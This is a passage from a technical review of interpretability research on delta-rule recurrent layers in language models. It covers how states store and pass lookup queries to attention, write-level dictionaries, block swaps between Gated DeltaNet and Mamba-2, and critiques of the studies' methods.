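| DeltaNet with a learned starting state | 40.5% | 1.969 |
| DeltaTTT | 50.5% | 1.952 |

The last three models rank in the same order on retrieval as on how much their writes reduced the squared error: 71% for DeltaNet, 76% with a learned starting state and 82% for DeltaTTT. But each model learned its own keys and values, and DeltaTTT has a larger state, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fit. The same problem affects Loo and colleagues' finding that a nonlinear state trained on squared error recalls more than Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2.

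### How much an exact solution adds

MesaNet allows a cleaner comparison. Without its solver, the Mesa layer is gated linear attention, so the two differ mainly in whether the layer solves the least-squares problem before it reads. Von Oswald and colleagues trained both, along with other recurrent layers, in otherwise identical billion-parameter models. They used the same data in the same order and tuned the learning rate separately for each model.

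| Layer | Treatment of the inner problem | Perplexity | Recall from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | Adds each pair | 10.99 | 39.6% |
| DeltaNet | One gradient step, no forgetting | 11.01 | 40.5% |
| Gated DeltaNet | One gradient step, with forgetting | 10.89 | 39.5% |
| Mesa layer | Exact solution, with forgetting | 10.83 | 41.8% |

Among the three layers with forget gates, perplexity improves as the solution becomes more exact, but recall improves only with the exact solver. The solver's advantage in recall over gated linear attention was slightly larger at 400 million parameters, 39.3% against 36.5%. A close fit therefore helps modestly. Solving the problem exactly lowered perplexity by about 1.5%, and the billion-parameter MesaNet was still more than ten points behind softmax attention in recall.

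The weight given to old pairs mattered far more than the precision of the fit. The original Mesa layer also solved its least-squares problem exactly, but it could not be trained with forget gates, which control that weight. At about 400 million parameters, its perplexity was roughly 3.2 points (23%) higher.

Changing the number of solver steps in a trained MesaNet provides a test that the LaCT experiment could not. Cutting the steps for every head did harm, but that may be because the model had trained with 30 steps, and the same objection applies to the extra steps in LaCT. Letting each head stop once its answer was accurate enough also cut most of the steps, yet it did no harm. The model therefore needed the solution that the steps reach, rather than the number of steps it was trained with.

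## What has been found inside trained delta-rule language models

Two 2026 studies analyze trained language models whose recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet. One traces single writes from the state to the predicted token, a task where knowing the update rule should help most. The other examines what whole groups of these layers do when a model looks something up.

### From a write to a prediction

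Suppose an investigator makes a small change to a Gated DeltaNet state just after token t_0 and leaves the text as it is. The change has the form of a write, ε a b^T, where b is the address, a is the content and ε is a small number. The layer computes its later keys, values and gates from the layers below, which the change does not reach. Every later term β_t v_t k_t^T is therefore the same with and without the change. Subtracting one run from the other cancels these terms and leaves a rule for D_t, the difference between the two states:

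D_t = α_t D_{t-1}(I − β_t k_t k_t^T),  D_{t_0} = ε a b^T

If all later keys are at right angles to b, later writes erase none of the change, and a read at token t returns the extra amount

ε G (b·q_t) a,  where G = α_{t_0+1} × … × α_t

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, extends this to the model's prediction. A token's logit is the score that the model gives it before turning scores into probabilities. It is the dot product of the network's final vector with the token's output embedding. Let u be that embedding, mapped back into the space of the head's output. If the later layers pass the head's output on without changing its direction, the logit changes by about

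Δℓ ≈ ε G (b·q_t)(a·u)

The three factors are the share of the write that the forget gates keep, how well the write's address matches the query, and how well its content matches the token.

The formula leaves out what later writes erase. Suppose ε = 0.1, a = 1 and b = (1, 0), and the next token has a forget gate of 0.9, a step size of 1 and the key (0.6, 0.8). The exact rule gives D = (0.0576, −0.0432), so a read with the query (1, 0) changes by 0.0576, whereas the simplified formula gives 0.09. An investigator could avoid this error by using the exact rule, since one run of the model supplies every quantity in it. The assumption about later layers is harder to remove, because the update rule does not cover them.

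Young compared the formula with measured logit changes in Qwen3.5-0.8B, using 50 learned write directions at four sizes each. The median R² was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Young describes the formula in the main text as having no fitted parameters, but reports in the appendix fitting G by least squares so that it could absorb the effects of later layers. This makes the agreement much less impressive. The agreement also holds only for the most likely tokens; for the 50th most likely token, R² was about 0.05.

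In another test, Young used the formula to choose a direction that should raise a target token's logit, then wrote that direction into one position of the state. The logit rose in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the formula's predictions of the size of the change were slightly worse than always guessing the average (R² = −0.06).

Larger edits did alter the text. Young wrote the chosen direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own write. Tokens the model had originally ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in every continuation, up from a third. With smaller or larger edits, they appeared in two thirds of continuations. Since all these rates are multiples of one third, the 300 trials at each size probably contain few independent outcomes. Target tokens that did not fit the context never appeared.

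The formula failed in a head of Qwen3.5-4B (R² = −0.05) and in Mamba-2 (R² = −0.07). Young attributes this to differences in the gate, but the path through the later layers is a more likely cause. Qwen3.5-4B has the same update rule as the smaller model. Mamba-2 also scales its old state by a gate, and it erases nothing, so a change to its state should be easier to follow.

*DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the known update to divide a change in a layer's output among its causes. Suppose that between two runs the forget gate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the old state from 2 to 3. The retained state then rises from 1 to 2.4. One way to split the 1.4 increase credits 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 to the state and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the gate. Reversing the order of the runs credits 0.5 to the state and 0.9 to the gate. *DeltaTrace* follows both orders back through the whole recurrence and averages them, which here gives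 0.65 and 0.75. Every key, value, query and gate receives a share, including those of earlier tokens. Within the layer, the shares add up exactly to the change in output. They measure how much each vector contributed to that change but don't show what the vector represents.

### A dictionary of writes

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to study what a model represents. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a set of directions. Its encoder gives each direction a coefficient, and nearly all of these are zero. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds up the results to reconstruct one of the model's internal vectors. Researchers then try to interpret a direction by reading the passages in which its coefficient is not zero.

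Young adapted this method to recurrent states. Each dictionary entry is a single outer product, like a write, so it takes 256 numbers to specify instead of the 16,384 in a full state. Young trained dictionaries of 2,048 entries on states from 5,000 web texts, with about 32 entries active at a time. Young trained them to reconstruct the whole state, which contains the remains of many writes, so an entry does not have to match any single write. In the head that Young studied most closely, in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, only 316 of the 2,048 entries were active on new text.

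Some entries have recognizable triggers. One responds to punctuation next to the numbers in a list, another to pieces of a proper noun just introduced in the text, and a third to continuations of factual statements. Young also reports heads in other layers that respond strongly to each of these entries. The head for the proper-noun entry is in layer 5. Nothing written in layer 9 can reach layer 5 while the model reads a fixed text, so this match must have another cause.

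An entry can also affect tokens that the model is very unlikely to produce. Young deleted the writes at 150 positions where one entry was active. This lowered the log-probability of "space", the word that the entry promotes most, by a median of 0.116. The model had ranked "space" about 68,000th among possible next tokens, so the change could not have affected the text it generated.

Retraining the dictionary from another random start reproduced fewer than 1% of the entries, although the number of entries of each broad type stayed similar. The entries are therefore one of many possible ways to divide up a state, not a list of the items the model stores.

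### Replacing the model's own writes

In the main test, Young checked whether an entry can take the place of a write. At a position where an entry is active, Young replaced the model's write with the entry multiplied by its coefficient and let the model continue. For comparison, Young deleted the write without replacing it, or replaced it with a random entry multiplied by the same coefficient. The table gives the median KL divergence between the altered and original predictions, which is zero when they are identical.

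| Layer | Learned entry | Write deleted | Random entry | Learned entry better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The learned entry did better than deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions, so the entries capture some of what the model uses from the writes. But deletion is a weak baseline. In layers 1 and 17, the median divergence with the learned entry was only about 30% lower than with deletion, so most of the damage remained.

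There is also reason for caution about the sizes of these divergences. On 20 other texts, Young removed the more write-like entries in the layer 9 head wherever they were active, and the model's loss rose by only 0.005 bits per token. That small increase is hard to reconcile with a typical divergence of 1.09 from deleting a single write in the same head.

An entry's resemblance to the model's writes does not explain why it works as a replacement. In the layer 9 head, entries that resembled the writes did better than deletion 91.4% of the time, compared with 89.0% for entries that did not, a difference that could be due to chance. An ordinary sparse autoencoder did equally well once Young reduced its reconstructed state to the strongest outer product.

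Results from other models support the same conclusion. Resemblance here is the median cosine similarity between the more write-like entries and the model's writes, where 1 means they have the same direction.

| Model | Resemblance | Learned entry better than deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Gated DeltaNet) | 0.26 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Gated DeltaNet) | 0.15 | 48% |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.997 | 48% |
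| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.18 | 45% |
| Mamba-2, 370 million parameters | 0.06 | 88% |

Replacement worked no better than deletion in DeltaNet, even though DeltaNet has the simplest form of the delta rule and the entries that most resemble its writes. Young argues that this is because a state without a forget gate keeps adding up earlier writes, so the entries learn the average direction of those writes and miss what is particular to the latest one.

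There may also have been little to detect, since deleting a write in the DeltaNet head gave a median divergence of only 0.00023. The expected order, with the learned entry best and the random entry worst, occurred at 17.7% of positions, close to the chance rate of one in six.

Young points to the dictionary's training goal as the reason the method failed on Qwen3.5-4B, because the dictionary reconstructed states well but its entries did not work as writes. A dictionary trained to replace writes might do better. Two models with the same update rule gave opposite results, so the rule alone does not determine whether the method works.

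### How delta-rule layers tell attention what to look up

Zeng and colleagues started from a behaviour, the dictionary lookup described earlier. Each prompt contains eight pairs and ends with the start of the answer, "The value of mango is", so the model only has to supply the next token. They tested two Qwen3.5 models and two of IBM's Granite 4.0 models, whose recurrent layers are Mamba-2.

Researchers cut the network off after each layer in turn to find where the lookup happens. In Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy stayed at chance until they included layer 19, a softmax layer, and then rose two thirds of the way to the full model's accuracy. They call such a layer a reader.

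Zeng and colleagues call each group of three Gated DeltaNet layers between the softmax layers a block. Accuracy fell to 0.01 when they zeroed the outputs of the recurrent layers in the first block, which they named the Encode block. But accuracy was still 1.00 when they replaced the block with one fixed linear map applied to each token separately, so this lookup task does not require the block's memory or the learning step built into its layers. The replacement raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 44.7, so the block has other functions outside this task.

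Removing the block just before the reader reduced the reader's attention to the correct dictionary entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later softmax layers recovered the answer. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the same removal cut accuracy to 0.13.

To find out what this block contributes, Zeng and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. They copied the block's output at the last token from a source prompt into the other prompt. Qwen3.5-9B then answered the source prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the prompt format. Copying any other block's output never had this effect. They named this one the Address block because its output determines which entry the reader looks up.

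The reader compares a query from the last token with keys from the dictionary, so the Address block could act on either. Zeng and colleagues recomputed the reader's attention with either the query or the keys taken from a run without the block. The reader favoured the correct entry on only about half the prompts when the query was replaced, but on every prompt when the keys were replaced, so the block mainly builds the query.

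The information for that query comes from the block's recurrent state. Zeng and colleagues ran both prompts up to, but not including, the last token, then copied the states of the block's three layers from the first prompt to the second. When the second prompt continued with its own last token, the answer changed to the first prompt's in 99% of cases. When they instead kept the second prompt's states and copied only the block's input at the last token, the answer never changed.

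The delta-rule layers here store the question, and the softmax layer then finds the value. The two prompts share a dictionary, so the copied states differ mainly in which key the question names. The delta rule's equations alone would suggest instead that the state stores "wood" under "mango" and returns it when queried.

The experiment copied whole states, so it does not show which writes carry the name of the key. The exact rule for D_t could help identify them. For the write made at "mango" in the question, the rule gives the part that survives to the last token and that the final query reads.

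### Several blocks in larger models

Zeng and colleagues repeated the removal and the transplant in six Qwen3.5 models, and the results below are averages over three prompt formats.

| Model | Address blocks | Answers redirected by transplant | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 2B | 1 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 4B | 1 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 9B | 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 27B | 5 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
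| 35B, of which 3B active per token | 3 | 0.75 | 0.34 |

In the four smaller models, one block guides three readers, because the first reader influences the later ones. In the two largest, different blocks guide different readers, so no single block can redirect the answer, and Zeng and colleagues had to transplant several together.

Removing a block and transplanting it can suggest opposite conclusions about whether it matters. In the 27B model, transplanting the five blocks almost always changes the answer, while removing them does no harm. Zeng and colleagues say that in the 4B and 9B models, which show the same pattern, later blocks also carry a weak signal about the question. The Address block's stronger signal overrides it, but the weak signal is enough when the Address block is removed. An investigator who used only removal would have missed the block that normally determines what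 the model looks up.

### Swapping blocks between Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2

If the Address block's function depended on the delta rule's error correction, a block from Mamba-2, which has no delta rule, should not be able to perform it.

Zeng and colleagues moved whole Address blocks between Qwen3.5 and Granite. The two model families represent information in different coordinates, so the researchers fitted linear maps to translate between them and left both models' weights unchanged. As controls, they removed the block, replaced it with a linear map, or inserted the other model's block with the outputs of its recurrent layers set to zero.

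| Block taken from → placed in | Accuracy with new block | Block removed | Linear map | New block, recurrent outputs zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite 1B | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Granite 1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite 7B | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Granite 7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The swap worked in three of the four directions, including one from Mamba-2 to Gated DeltaNet. The controls scored low, so the fitted maps alone cannot explain these successes. In the fourth direction, Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy right after layer 19 so that later readers could not compensate. The intact model reached 0.75 there. The swap may have done poorly because it left out the softmax layer that normally sits between Granite 7B's two Address blocks.

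The two update rules may also differ little on this task. Both make the same write when the state returns nothing for a new key, and remembering one word from a question for a few tokens may rarely require a correction. If so, either layer gives the block the state it needs to carry the word forward.

The update rule describes exactly how a single write affects a later read, but it did not predict the Address block's function and was not necessary for that function.

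### Retrieval in other recurrent and hybrid models

Arora and colleagues found that DeltaNet can perform a whole lookup by itself in small models without softmax layers. In the same experiments, Mamba reached 96% accuracy on the recall task with one layer and 91% with two, while softmax attention failed with one. The delta rule can thus either perform the retrieval or prepare the query for it, depending on which other layers the network has.

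Language models trained on ordinary text show a different pattern from these small models. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) report in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* that both transformers and Mamba models retrieve in two stages. "Gather" heads condense each segment of a text, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, into its last token. "Aggregate" heads then pick out the relevant summary. Bick and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Arora and colleagues to having studied large pretrained models rather than shallow models on synthetic tasks.

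Very few heads do this. In a shortened version of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, switching off one such head cut accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU from 66% to 25%, the level of random guessing. Mamba models needed more heads and were less precise. Bick and colleagues trained Mamba-2 layers one by one to imitate Llama's layers, and the assembled model scored 33%. Restoring two of Llama's attention heads in layer 17 raised the score to 50%.

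In Zamba2-7B, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention, the aggregating heads are in the attention layers. Disabling nine of them lowered MMLU accuracy from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on general-knowledge tests stayed at about 70%. Zeng and colleagues compare their reader to an aggregating head and their Encode block to a gathering head. The two-stage account has no counterpart to the Address block and does not explain how an aggregating head receives its query.

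Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, went further and concluded that the recurrent layers in other hybrids contribute nothing to retrieval. When they removed attention from two RecurrentGemma models and from Jamba, the models could no longer find an item hidden in a long text, even if the prompt repeated the text and the question. Keeping about 15% of the attention heads was enough for nearly perfect retrieval.

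Their experiment shows that attention is necessary, a weaker claim. If recurrent layers build the query and attention uses it, removing either will break retrieval. In the Qwen3.5 and Granite models, removing just the first recurrent layer cut accuracy to 0.05 or less with every softmax layer intact. RecurrentGemma and Jamba may divide the work differently, but removing attention cannot show whether they do. If recurrent layers help build queries, that could also explain why removing the low-rank recurrent heads from Qwen3-Next, in the experiment described earlier, halved its accuracy at finding hidden items even though its softmax layers were intact.

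In purely recurrent models, the lookup has to pass through a state. *Towards Universality* (2024) located that state in a Mamba language model using path patching, a form of activation patching in which the change spreads only along chosen connections. In the test sequences, a token A comes before B and then appears again. Changing the state in layer 17 just before the second A harmed the prediction of B the most. Changing it in layer 20 had a weaker effect, and in most other layers almost none.

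Finding one set of important components does not rule out others. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied heads in Mamba-2 whose write strength rises sharply at the marker that opens a text. A model with 2.7 billion parameters had 254 such heads, about 5% of the total. Silencing them made predictions just after the marker much worse and reduced success at finding a hidden item from 30 out of 30 to none. But another set of heads, which shared only 13 with the first, affected those predictions at least as much.

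Jiang and Zhang also changed only the write strengths they had used to select the heads. This raised the loss by at most 0.16, whereas suppressing the same heads' outputs raised it by 1.5 to 7.3. The write strengths were useful for finding important heads, but those heads' contributions depended little on how their write strengths varied from token to token.
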